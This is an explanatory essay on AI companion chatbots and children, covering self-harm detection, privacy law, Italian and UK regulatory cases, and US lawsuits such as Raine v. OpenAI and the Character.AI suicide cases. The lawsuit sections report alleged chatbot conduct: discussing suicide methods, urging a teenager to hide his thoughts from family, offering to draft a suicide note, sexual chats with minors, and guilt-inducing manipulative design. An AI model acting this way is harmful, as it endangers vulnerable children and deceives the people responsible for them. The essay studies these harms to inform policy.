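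Another option is to let the teenager choose the adult, such as an aunt or a football coach. The evidence for this is unusually good. King, Arango and colleagues (2019) followed up a trial of 448 American teenagers admitted to hospital because of suicide risk. All received the usual treatment, and half also nominated caring adults, whom the researchers trained and then telephoned regularly for three months. Between 11 and 14 years later, 13 of the teenagers who received only the usual treatment had died, from any cause, compared with 2 of those who had also nominated adults. The number of deaths was small, and the adults had far more preparation than an alert could provide. Parents also had to approve the adults, so the trial doesn't show what happens when a teenager picks someone in secret.

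OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature is closed to anyone under 18, although teenagers with unsafe parents arguably need it more than adults do. A company could let a teenager name a second adult when their account is linked to a parent's, before any crisis, and contact that person if the chat suggests danger at home. The company would have to check who the adult is, because a teenager might name someone who is grooming them.

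Instead of sending an alert, a human reviewer could have the chatbot ask the girl whether home is safe, offer her a counsellor, or call the emergency services if she is in immediate danger. Meta is building a way to do this for its chatbot, and OpenAI said in 2025 that it was working out when to contact emergency services if it couldn't reach a parent. However, reviewers still read what the girl wrote, and a visit from the police may frighten her more than her mother would.

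A service could sensibly offer the child a counsellor first, then contact an adult the child has chosen, and alert a parent when the danger is serious and nothing suggests that the parent is part of it. But if the child refuses every offer, the service may have no one to contact except a parent or the police.

### What a parent's consent can't authorise

In most countries, an alert is easier to defend legally if both parent and child have agreed to it. In India, though, a parent's consent covers only ordinary data processing and doesn't lift the ban on monitoring children.

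Meta extended Instagram's search alerts to India in 2026, before the ban on behavioural monitoring of children takes effect in May 2027. The alerts work by counting a teenager's searches over a period, which looks very much like behavioural monitoring. Meta requires repeated searches to avoid needless alerts, but this also makes the feature harder to defend. An alert based on one explicit message has a better chance of falling outside the ban, but would probably be wrong more often.

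Requiring parental consent can also exclude children. Kennedy (2026) argues in *What India's Online Child Safety Rules Must Get Right* that parental consent becomes a problem when it is a child's only route to a service. A 16-year-old in India whose father refuses consent can't lawfully use an AI companion, so she can't reach a crisis line through it either. General Comment 25 recommends that children not need a parent's consent for preventive or counselling services online, but an ordinary companion app would have difficulty qualifying as one.

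## What have regulators and courts acted against?

Regulators have mostly acted against AI companions over missing age checks and careless handling of data, while bereaved families have sued over failures to protect their children. Italy's data protection authority fined two chatbot companies, but a court annulled the larger fine. In the United States, families have reached settlements and won one important early ruling, but none of the best-known lawsuits over a teenager's death seems to have reached a verdict.

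| Case | Main complaint | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Italy: Replika | No age checks, no clear legal basis, poor privacy information | €5 million fine in 2025, under appeal |
| Italy: ChatGPT | The same, plus an unreported data breach | €15 million fine in 2024, annulled in 2026 |
| Belgium: Chai | No process for managing risks, weak age checks | No decision seems to be public |
| UK: Snapchat's My AI | Poor risk assessment before launch | Closed in 2024 without a penalty |
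| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Dangerous design, no protection for a suicidal boy | Settlement announced in 2026 |
| Juliana Peralta's family, Colorado | Sexual chats, no response to suicidal talk | Settlement announced in 2026 |
| Raine v. OpenAI | Dangerous design, detecting danger without stopping it | Joined with similar cases in 2026 |
| Kentucky v. Character Technologies | Harm to children, misuse of their data | Filed in 2026 |

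### Replika's missing age checks

Replika's maker, the American company Luka, says the app is only for adults. In February 2023, the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data because of the risks to children. The Garante found in its final decision, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), that the app asked new users for a name, an email address and a gender, but not an age, and had no way to block users who said they were minors. Luka told the Garante that the app had already had an age gate.

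In June 2023, the Garante agreed to suspend its order if Luka met six conditions. Luka had to ask users' ages at registration and prevent children it had turned away from immediately trying again with another birth date. It also had to submit a plan for keeping minors out, "possibly supported by a language analysis mechanism", meaning software that checks what users write for signs that they are children.

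The 2025 decision found that, when the Garante first intervened, Luka had not identified a legal basis for each use of people's data, had given unclear privacy information and had no age checks. According to the Garante's *AI* press release, the fine was €5 million and an appeal was pending.

The Garante reasoned that Luka had collected too much data by failing to keep children out, because an adults-only service has no need for any child's data. It based this on the GDPR's data minimisation principle, which companies often cite as a reason not to check ages. It rejected the separate charge that Luka had broken the rules on children's consent, because Luka didn't offer the service to children.

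When the Garante tested the age checks that Luka had added since 2023, it found three weaknesses:

- A child could register with a false birth date, later change it to the real one and keep using the app.
- A child whom the app had refused could get around the 24-hour wait by using a private browsing window and another email address.
- The app asked users to confirm their age only if they stated outright that they were under 18, and ignored other clear signs.

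The Garante, Italy's privacy regulator, gave the companion company Luka 30 days to fix these problems. This meant Luka had to pay more attention to what its users write, in order to protect children. The order doesn't require weeks of profiling, since a single message can contain a clear sign that the user is a child. But it is hard to reconcile with the view that European privacy law forbids a service from reading chats for this purpose.

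The case is less conclusive about self-harm detection. Luka told the Garante that its filters could recognise language about self-harm and make the chatbot change the subject or offer self-help resources. None of the breaches the Garante found concerns these filters, but it didn't approve them either, and it left the question of Luka's legal bases to a separate investigation.

Luka also argued that users who volunteer sensitive information have explicitly consented to its use. The Garante had cited Article 9, the GDPR's rule on health data and other sensitive information, in its emergency order but not in its later charges. The decision therefore leaves unclear whether companies can score a user's suicide risk without asking for explicit consent.

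### The annulled fine against OpenAI

The Garante began investigating ChatGPT after a data breach on 20 March 2023. On 30 March it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italians' data, and it conditionally suspended the ban in April. The Garante's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. Besides the lack of age checks, the Garante objected that OpenAI had not reported the breach to it, shown a legal basis for training its models on personal data, or given people enough information.

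The Court of Rome annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 without considering whether OpenAI had broken these rules. Tribunale di Roma (2026) applied the GDPR's "one-stop shop", under which a company with a base in the EU answers mainly to the data protection authority of the country where it is based. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU base in February 2024, nine months before the fine. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended before February 2024. The judge disagreed, partly because a court would then have to examine the breaches before it could decide which authority had jurisdiction.

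The judge decided the case on the first of OpenAI's ten objections, so the allegation about age checks remains open. In its summary, *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), the law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take up the allegation.

The ruling doesn't obviously help Luka's own appeal. Luka claimed to have a base in the Netherlands, but the Garante found no evidence of one, and Luka had not given the Dutch company's name.

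The temporary ban may have achieved more than the fine. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that OpenAI added a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age check within weeks. By March 2026, no other European authority had issued a final decision about ChatGPT's launch. However, Pierre Dewitte, who helped bring the Belgian complaints against Chai, calls the age gates on ChatGPT and Replika "window dressing" in *The risks of AI companion chatbots*. The Garante's own tests of Replika two years later largely support his criticism of that app.

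### Chai and My AI: did anyone assess the risks?

In 2023, newspapers reported that a Belgian man had killed himself after weeks of conversations with "Eliza", a chatbot on the Chai app. According to *Stealing Hearts, and Data* (Browning, 2026), a law review article by a retired Texas judge, the chatbot had encouraged him to join it in paradise. The man was an adult, but many of Chai's users are minors, and the app's chatbots could be sexually explicit.

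Dewitte and his colleagues complained about Chai to Belgium's data protection authority and to its consumer protection service. They mainly argued that Chai had no process for finding and reducing risks to its users. They also objected to Chai's weak age checks, its advertising, and a system that rewarded outside developers for keeping users engaged rather than safe. Neither authority seems to have published a decision.

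The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, investigated a similar problem at Snap, the owner of Snapchat. British law requires a company to assess the risks before it uses personal data in ways likely to endanger people's rights. In October 2023, the ICO issued a preliminary notice that Snap might not have assessed the risks properly before launching its chatbot, My AI, particularly for users aged 13 to 17. Snap revised its assessment, and the ICO closed the case in May 2024 without a penalty.

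The ICO decided only that the revised risk assessment for My AI met the legal requirement, and didn't certify that the chatbot was safe for a 13-year-old. The case matters for self-harm detection because a company would have to justify reading a child's messages for signs of danger in its risk assessment. It could also explain there what might happen to the child if the company didn't read them.

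### Sewell Setzer and Juliana Peralta

Sewell Setzer, a boy from Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023, soon after he turned 14. He became attached to a chatbot based on a character from *Game of Thrones*, and he died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in October 2024. She argued that the company had designed the app to manipulate children. According to eWEEK's *Google and Character.AI Settle Teen Suicide Lawsuits*, the court documents also allege that the app had no way to protect teenagers who expressed thoughts of self-harm or to alert an adult.

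In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case. She decided several legal questions but made no finding about what caused Sewell's death, because a judge at this stage assumes that the plaintiff's account is true and asks only whether it would justify a claim.

The most important question was whether a chatbot app is a product, because under product liability law a company can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes Judge Conway's ruling that Character.AI is a product so far as the claims concern defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". A missing age check or crisis response would count as a defect in the app, while a chatbot's gloomy opinion about life might count as an idea or expression.

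The companies also argued that the First Amendment protects what chatbots write. The Free Speech Center reports that Conway was "not prepared" to treat the output as speech "at this stage", though she let Character Technologies rely on its users' right to receive it. She also let the claims against Google continue but, according to Futurism, dismissed the claim that the defendants had intentionally caused emotional distress.

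The case ended before a higher court could review these answers. Character.AI and Google agreed "in principle" to settle in January 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The court then dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or ask to reopen it (JURIST, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*). Conway's ruling may persuade other judges, but they don't have to follow it.

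The defendants also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas. ABC 17 News reported that the terms were not immediately available. A settlement is not an admission of fault, and it doesn't show which safety measures a court would have required.

One of the Colorado cases concerned Juliana Peralta, whose family sued in September 2025. She was 13 when she started using AI chatbots and died by suicide within a year, according to a photo caption in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026). The lawsuit alleged that chatbots on Character.AI had sexually explicit conversations with her. It also alleged that when she told one she was going to write a suicide letter, the app neither escalated the conversation nor gave her crisis resources, eWEEK reports.

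If that is accurate, detecting the danger required no history. Juliana's message was explicit, and a simple keyword list would have caught the word "suicide".

Context's *Chatbots pose challenge to guarding child mental health* reports that two Texas families alleged Character.AI's chatbots encouraged an autistic 17-year-old to kill his parents and exposed an 11-year-old girl to sexual content. Checking the chatbots' replies might have prevented both alleged harms.

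Garcia complained that nobody responded to her son, but in written testimony to the US Senate she also criticised chatbot "memory that captures a psychiatric profile of our kids" (Garcia, 2025). These complaints are compatible because a company can answer a suicidal message without keeping a detailed profile of the child who sent it. It would therefore be wrong to read these lawsuits as demands for more surveillance.

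### Adam Raine and the 377 flagged messages

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, started using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024. Within months he was confiding in it about his anxiety and then about suicide. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025. That August, his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, claiming defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death.

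Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with Adam, urged him to keep his thoughts from his family and offered to draft a suicide note. The complaint quotes extensively from his chats.

The parents also allege that OpenAI's software had detected the danger. Its systems flagged 377 of the messages as self-harm content, according to Fortune (2025), some of them with more than 90% confidence, according to the law firm Tyson & Mendes. In the complaint, the parents describe a decline that OpenAI's systems "tracked but never stopped". They argue that the company could have ended the conversations or sent them to a human reviewer, and that it already used such technology to block requests for copyrighted material, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports.

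If the parents are right, a more accurate classifier would not have helped Adam, because the company did too little with the warnings it had. Detection without a response intrudes on a minor's privacy without protecting him, since the company still holds hundreds of automated judgments about his state of mind.

A single flag could easily be a false alarm, but 377 on one account are much harder to dismiss. To notice that total, a service has to count a user's flags over weeks or months, which is longitudinal detection. It can act on one message that the software flags with 90% confidence without keeping such a record. The case is therefore a stronger argument for responding to individual messages than for keeping long histories.

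The parents also blame changes to OpenAI's instructions to its models. They say ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, OpenAI told it to give users space "to feel heard and understood" and not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, the company removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and instead told the model to "take extra care in risky situations". According to the complaint, Adam's chats rose from a few dozen a day in January to more than 300 a day by April.

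The timing doesn't prove that the new instructions caused the increase. Refusing to discuss suicide isn't clearly safer, because clinicians normally talk to suicidal teenagers about their suicidal thoughts, and a child the chatbot turns away may tell no one else. But continuing the conversation is defensible only if the chatbot never helps plan a suicide and the service brings in a person when the danger grows. The parents allege that OpenAI failed at both.

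OpenAI responded that it trains ChatGPT to direct people to crisis lines. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that it also admitted some safeguards might not work in longer conversations. In a court filing that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It said the chatbot had told him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use by getting around its safeguards.

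Both sides could be right about the numbers, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line 100 times and still give dangerous answers in between. A boy who has ignored that advice dozens of times probably needs something other than an automated system repeating it.

The family's original complaint asked the court to order OpenAI to check users' ages, automatically end conversations about suicide methods, and alert parents when a minor expresses suicidal thoughts. If the court granted all three requests, OpenAI would have to monitor young users more closely than most privacy laws encourage. A court would then have to decide how to reconcile the order with those laws, which no settlement has done.

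In January 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated the case with other lawsuits against OpenAI under the name *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), so that one judge can handle their shared evidence and legal questions. The group includes 13 cases according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) and 12 according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Some of the cases concern adults. The judge paused the cases until a trial judge was assigned and did not rule on whether any allegations were true.

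### Lawsuits by states

State attorneys general can sue without proving that a chatbot caused a particular death. They usually rely on consumer protection law, which may only require them to show that a company misled families about its product's safety or treated them unfairly.

Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026, apparently the first state to take a companion company to court. The lawsuit accused the company of exposing children to sexual content and encouraging self-harm, and it also used the state's data privacy law to accuse the company of exploiting children's data. Utah had made similar safety and privacy claims against Snap in June 2025, accusing it of misleading users about My AI's safety and about what it did with their information.

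Character.AI's bankruptcy makes the cases against it harder to predict. American bankruptcy law pauses most private lawsuits against a bankrupt company, but usually lets a state continue to enforce its consumer protection laws. Kentucky might therefore still win an order about how the company treats children, but would have to compete with other creditors for any money.

### Orders to explain

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how their companion chatbots affect children. The FTC asked how the companies test and monitor for harm, enforce age limits, profit from engagement and use what people tell the chatbots. It issued the orders under its power to study an industry, without accusing any company of breaking the law, but the answers could lead to a case.

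In January 2025, the Young People's Alliance, an American non-profit, complained to the FTC that Replika used deceptive advertising and manipulative design to make lonely people dependent on it, according to Context. The same month, the FTC referred a complaint to the Justice Department about My AI's risks to young users, but didn't publish the details.

In October 2025, Australia's eSafety sent legal notices requiring the companies behind Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI to explain how they protect children from sexual conversations and encouragement to self-harm. A company that refuses to answer can be fined up to A$825,000 a day. eSafety's finding that four companion services lacked robust age checks seems to be based on these answers.

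These notices can reveal things that a lawsuit would take years to uncover, such as whether a company checks its chatbot's replies at all. But they can only get the company to change by embarrassing it or by supporting a later penalty.

In January 2026, the UK regulator Ofcom began investigating whether the age checks used by Novi, which runs a companion chatbot, keep children away from pornography. Ofcom also investigated X that month over sexual images made with its chatbot, Grok. The regulator said it couldn't investigate the separate Grok app over the creation of illegal images, because the Online Safety Act doesn't cover every chatbot. Neither investigation was about whether a service had noticed a child in distress.

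### Has anyone been penalised for protecting a child?

None of these authorities or courts penalised a service for monitoring a child to protect them. The Garante punished Luka for missing age checks, poor privacy information and no clear legal basis for processing data, and told it to watch more carefully for signs that a user was a child. The families sued because companies did too little in response to what users had told them.

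The lack of a known penalty for protective monitoring doesn't prove that it is lawful. The Garante never decided whether Luka's self-harm filters complied with the GDPR, and the ICO examined Snap's risk assessment rather than any system for detecting suicidal children. India's ban on monitoring children doesn't take effect until May 2027, so India can't have penalised anyone under it yet. If a company quietly drops a safety feature after a regulator raises doubts, there is also no penalty to find.

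Privacy law can also limit monitoring even when no one is penalized. In the New Mexico case against Meta, for example, the judge concluded that COPPA restricted what he could order the company to do to protect children.

The nearest direct challenge to protective monitoring is a lawsuit that current and former students in Lawrence, Kansas, filed in August 2025 over their school district's use of Gaggle's monitoring software. They argued that the monitoring was an unconstitutional search. That argument would be hard to use against an AI companion company, because the US Constitution's limits on searches apply to public bodies, not private businesses. But the lawsuit shows that children may object to being monitored for their own safety, and that some will sue.

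These are prominent cases from a handful of countries, not the result of a systematic search for penalties over protective monitoring. Such a search would have to cover the decisions of every European data protection authority, including those about schools, social networks and children's apps, as well as court records elsewhere. A regulator may therefore already have punished a company for monitoring a child too closely, even though the company meant to protect the child.

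## Does restricting monitoring make children less safe?

Restricting monitoring probably makes some children less safe, but it depends on what the law restricts. If a service can't check a child's messages for danger at all, it will miss even a plain suicidal statement. The harm from stopping it from keeping the child's history is less certain, because nobody has measured how many more children a longer record would help. The groups that argue over these rules disagree about values and about facts that researchers could check.

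### What each side wants

CIPPIC's *Digital Companions, Real Consequences* (2025), an opinion piece from a Canadian internet-law clinic, argues for more monitoring by comparing AI companions to cars. Governments require seat belts, manufacturers fit them, and parents teach children to wear them. It says the law should likewise make companies check ages by methods that children can't easily evade, flag and report harmful conversations, and track "patterns that signal danger". The author doesn't trust voluntary promises, because companies design these products to keep people talking.

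Not all child-safety groups want longer records. Robbie Torney (2025) of Common Sense Media told the US Senate that chatbots pose "unacceptable risks" to children, and the group supported New York's new chatbot law. Its fact sheet on the bill, *Advanced AI Chatbots*, lists "user data retention" among the companionship-simulating features that companies should not offer minors. The group therefore backed a limit that may stop a service from connecting a child's remarks on different days.

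The main privacy objection is that data collected for safety becomes a store of children's most sensitive moments. EFF's *Concerns with the SCREEN Act, KOSA, the Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), a letter to a Senate committee, criticizes the CHATBOT Act for making companies offer parents a full record of a teenager's conversations. EFF calls such an archive a "valuable vault of extremely personal information" that would attract hackers, identity thieves and litigants. It also objects to a clause in the Youth AI Privacy Act that lets companies collect a known minor's data to address "harm to users", because the bill doesn't define the harm. EFF would give everyone the same privacy protections, so that companies wouldn't need to know which users are children. EFF doesn't explain in the letter how a service would then notice a suicidal child.

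Straight Arrow's *The privacy paradox* reports that other privacy groups, including EPIC and the digital rights group Public Knowledge, support that bill. It would require services to detect suicidal talk, while restricting long-term memory and banning the profiling of minors. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the campaign group Oakland Privacy asked for a stronger version of Adam's Law, while business groups opposed the bill as too prescriptive.

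Industry-aligned analysts prefer narrower rules. Ambrose wants parents to be able to mark a device as a child's, and wants chatbots to refer children to crisis services when they express suicidal thoughts. She opposes age checks for all users, bans for minors and legal time limits. Her best argument is that a vague duty to prevent harm would lead companies to block helpful conversations about mental health or sexuality rather than risk being sued. But she also proposes that companions acting as therapists or teachers should have to report abuse, as those professionals do, which would require companies to detect it.

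Critics of India's ban on behavioural monitoring say it covers too much. *Empowering Young Minds* (Jugiani, 2025), written when the rules were still in draft, argues that monitoring can reveal bullying, predators and harmful content early enough for someone to step in. Jugiani would allow monitoring for safety, forbid profiling for advertising, and give teenagers more control than younger children. But the essay also defends monitoring that personalises content and supports advertising based on context. A supporter of the ban could reply that this shows how an exception made for safety can expand to cover commercial uses.

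The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child takes a position close to Jugiani's on advertising. In its General Comment No. 25, the Committee asks countries to prohibit the profiling of children for commercial purposes, but accepts some monitoring in a child's best interests. It also gives weight to a child's right to information, which the other groups often treat as secondary. It holds that safety technology should keep harmful material from children without restricting their access to other information.

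### Does safety data stay limited to safety?

The privacy policies of companion apps give little reason to assume that restricting monitoring makes children less safe. AI Accountability Lab read the policies of Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. All five mention using people's data to train AI and acknowledge using data for advertising, though it is often unclear whether the advertising data includes conversations. Linky and Nomi say they may use personal data for "any purpose". Replika describes training as necessary to its contract with the user, which implies that users can't refuse.

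These clauses show what the companies' policies allow, and the researchers didn't establish what the companies actually do with conversations. But a policy that allows data to be used for any purpose would let a company use a child's self-harm score to choose which advertisements she sees.

Character.AI's bankruptcy is an example of safety data leaving its original setting. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), the company had linked each chat to a user's profile, and the package for sale included its risk scores for flagged users. Under the terms proposed in November 2026, the buyer would not have had to follow Character.AI's privacy policies or honour requests to delete data. This is the account of the 42 attorneys general who objected to the sale, and no court has ruled on it.

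Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) reports that Character.AI's policy had told users "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration" but did not rule out transferring their data, so users may have relied on a protection they didn't have.

The sale terms have since improved for children. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names Smirks and Pangs as the winning bidder, with an offer of more than $32 million, and states that the buyer will not receive any under-18 accounts or associated data. The company says the buyer will keep running the platform and is not a data broker. The court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

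This exclusion can only protect children whom the company knows about. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) reports more than 2.1 million accounts registered to minors. The buyer would still receive the data of a child who registered as an adult and whom the company never identified as a minor. It would probably also receive the data of a user who wrote to a chatbot at 15 and has since turned 18.

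The buyer also gets the AI models. Bryan Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, argues that the court should pause the sale until it knows how the company built the models, because the company may have had no right to some of the data it used. If children's chats helped train a model, withholding their accounts from the buyer doesn't undo the training.

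EFF's worry about a vault is therefore realistic, but this vault is mostly ordinary chat histories, which the company kept so that users could return to their characters. A company that deleted old chats and kept only short-lived risk scores would have had much less to sell.

### Do children confide less when watched?

No published experiment seems to have compared what teenagers write when they are told that a companion scores their messages for risk with what other teenagers write when they are told nothing. Experiments in other settings suggest that people hold back when they think someone is watching.

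Turner, Ku and colleagues (1998) surveyed about 1,700 American boys aged 15 to 19 on sensitive behaviour. They randomly assigned each boy to answer on paper or on a computer that read the questions through headphones, which felt more private. On the computer, 5.5% reported sexual contact with another male, compared with 1.5% on paper. In *It's Only a Computer*, Lucas, Gratch and colleagues (2014) had adults talk to an on-screen interviewer. Those who thought software was running it were less afraid of revealing things about themselves, and showed more sadness, than those who thought a person was running it.

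These results suggest that a score no person reads would discourage children less than human review or, as with doctors, the prospect that a parent might find out. But distant surveillance can change behaviour too. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) found that views of Wikipedia articles related to terrorism fell sharply after June 2013, when newspapers revealed how widely the American government monitored the internet. Very few of those readers can have thought an official was personally watching them.

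Age checks may have a similar effect. One user quoted in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* stopped using a platform that asked for a face scan because they feared being hacked or identified. EFF expects others to do the same, though we can't tell from one account how many will.

Monitoring children without telling them would be a serious deception, although it could keep them from censoring themselves. General Comment 25 specifically warns against surveillance without the child's knowledge. A company that tells children about the monitoring has to accept that some will say less.

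### Missed signs or harmful design?

The case for prioritizing stricter monitoring also depends on what causes the harm. Better detection should help if children come to harm mainly because services miss warning signs. But if the products themselves draw children into dependence, companies can reduce the harm by changing the products, without monitoring anyone.

The evidence on whether restricting monitoring makes children less safe is mixed. Straight Arrow cites tests by Common Sense Media and Stanford Medicine in which chatbots handled direct statements such as "I want to die" but consistently failed when distress was subtle or developed over time. Two tests of ChatGPT's parental alerts leave unclear how much a child's history would help. Brinsa reports in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* that one team received alerts only on older accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations.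 In another team's test, however, ChatGPT alerted two of four newly linked parents less than 15 minutes after the supposed teenager began asking about suicide.

AI Accountability Lab counted 276 "dark patterns", or interface choices likely to manipulate users, in the five apps. Linky, Paradot and Replika score the user's "relationship" with a character and unlock features as the score rises. When a user said goodbye, characters often acted hurt or confused and asked the user to justify leaving.

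Teenagers also worry about becoming attached to AI and dependent on it. *What Parents Can See* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, found that this was the risk they raised most often, in 19% of their accounts compared with 16% of parents'. Some said that AI had replaced time with friends, or that they now told it things they would once have told their parents. People who post on Reddit about AI aren't typical, and the risk they mention most may not be the most harmful.

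Groups with different politics have reached similar conclusions about design. America First Policy Institute's *Child Safety Through Parental Authority* uses the lawsuits to argue that chatbots turned children against their parents. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It’s Time for Accountability* (2026) calls for companies to have a legal duty of care.

Design changes should come first, because removing a relationship score or a goodbye message that makes children feel guilty doesn't reduce any child's privacy. But these changes can't replace detection. Many children become suicidal for reasons unrelated to a chatbot, and a child may confide suicidal thoughts even to a well-designed one.

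### Excluding children instead

A service could avoid the problem by keeping children out. Character.AI came close on 25 November 2025, when it ended open-ended chat for under-18s. Minors can still make videos and stories with its characters, according to eSafety. Tom Jones reported in *Teens are upset that they can’t speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore* that these users had less than four weeks' notice, during which the company limited them to two hours of chat a day.

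Child-safety advocates praised the decision, though Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported doubts about the age checks. KnowTechie's *Character.ai introduces Stories* described both anger and relief among teenagers on Reddit, including one user who was angry but glad that their addiction might end.

Not all minors left the platform. In October 2026, KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* reported that it had about 12 million monthly users, at least 2 million of them children. Many may have been using the features still open to them. Others probably kept chatting by posing as adults, since *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes the age restrictions as easy to evade with a false age.

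Nobody seems to have published data on where the rest went. Some may have moved to ChatGPT or another general assistant, some to a companion app with weaker protections, and some back to their friends. These outcomes differ so much that we can't tell from current evidence whether the ban succeeded or failed. A child who stays by posing as an adult is worse off in one respect, because the service no longer treats her as needing extra protection.

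Excluding children also takes AI companions away from those who benefit from them. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* groups young people's uses of Character.AI into emotional relief, play and working out who they are. One teenager in *What Parents Can See* treated an AI as a close friend because making friends locally had been hard. Users in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* described age restrictions as the loss of a way to cope, and asked for alternatives and time to adjust. One preferred sensible limits and a block on sexual material to complete removal. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) groups the ban with disruptions such as an app's closure or Replika's removal of erotic role-play, which can make a user lose a relationship that felt real.

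The best-known studies of chatbots' benefits and harms involve adults. Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 30 said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The survey relied on self-reports from people who had kept using the app, so it would have missed anyone who left because it made things worse. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 adults who used ChatGPT for four weeks and found that heavier users were lonelier and more dependent on it. The participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

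The proposed GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors across the United States. In Biometric Update's *US lawmakers move to restrict AI chatbots used by kids*, Haley McNamara of the National Center on Sexual Exploitation argues that "the time to just trust AI chatbots with our kids is over". EFF replies that the bill treats a 7-year-old and a 17-year-old alike, and would deny teenagers a place to ask questions without shame. The case for a ban is much stronger for the 7-year-old, who is less able to understand what a companion is and has less need for private advice. A ban would still involve collecting data, because services would have to check or infer users' ages to enforce it.

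### Testing a 30-day risk score

Courts in Europe and India use versions of a proportionality test to decide whether a limit on privacy is justified. They consider whether the measure has a legitimate aim, whether it works, whether something less intrusive would work as well, and whether the benefit outweighs the harm.

Suppose a companion service wants to keep a self-harm risk score for every minor. A classifier updates the score after each chat, and the service deletes each entry after 30 days. If the score rises high enough, the chatbot asks the child whether she is safe and offers her a counsellor. The service has 100,000 young users, 500 of whom are at risk in a given month. These figures and those below are invented.

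1. **Aim.** Preventing suicide is plainly a legitimate aim. The proposal fails here only if the company also wants the score for something else, such as advertising or keeping children engaged.
2. **Effectiveness.** Checking each chat separately finds 70% of the children at risk, or 350. The 30-day score raises this to 80%, or 400. But if one in eight at-risk children stops confiding because of the score, the service finds 80% of about 437, which is 350 again, and the whole gain disappears.
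3. **Less intrusive means.** The service could check single chats, ask better follow-up questions or keep the score on the child's phone. The proposal passes only if none of these would find roughly the same 50 extra children.
4. **Balance.** The service scores 2,000 children for each extra child it finds. If the score also raises false alarms from 1% to 1.5% of the other children, about 500 more of them get an unnecessary question about suicide. That is a small harm if the data stays secure and nobody else sees it, and a much larger one if a buyer acquires the scores.

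None of the groups seems to have assessed this exact proposal, so the table infers their answers from their wider positions.

| Position | Deciding step | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters of detection duties | Balance | Yes, because a child's life outweighs a brief record |
| Privacy groups that fear a "vault" | Balance | No, because the company may lose, sell or reuse the scores |
| Industry-aligned analysts | Less intrusive means | Not as a legal duty, because crisis referrals and parental tools are narrower |
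| Indian critics of the ban | Aim | Yes, if the company uses the score only for safety |
| Children's rights bodies | Less intrusive means | Doubtful, because it covers every child routinely |

The score's effectiveness doesn't settle the question for any side, but it is the part of the argument with the least evidence. If the score helped find 50 more children, privacy groups would have to explain why those children matter less than the risk of a leak. If it helped find none, its supporters would have no benefit to weigh against that risk.

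A narrower version would start scoring a child only after the first warning sign. If single-chat checks wrongly flag 1% of children who aren't at risk, the service would score about 1,350 children instead of 100,000. But it would not score the 150 at-risk children those checks miss, whom the longer record was meant to find. If the service started scoring at milder signs, such as sleeplessness or leaving a team, it would find some of those 150, but it would also keep records on thousands of children who are tired and not at risk.
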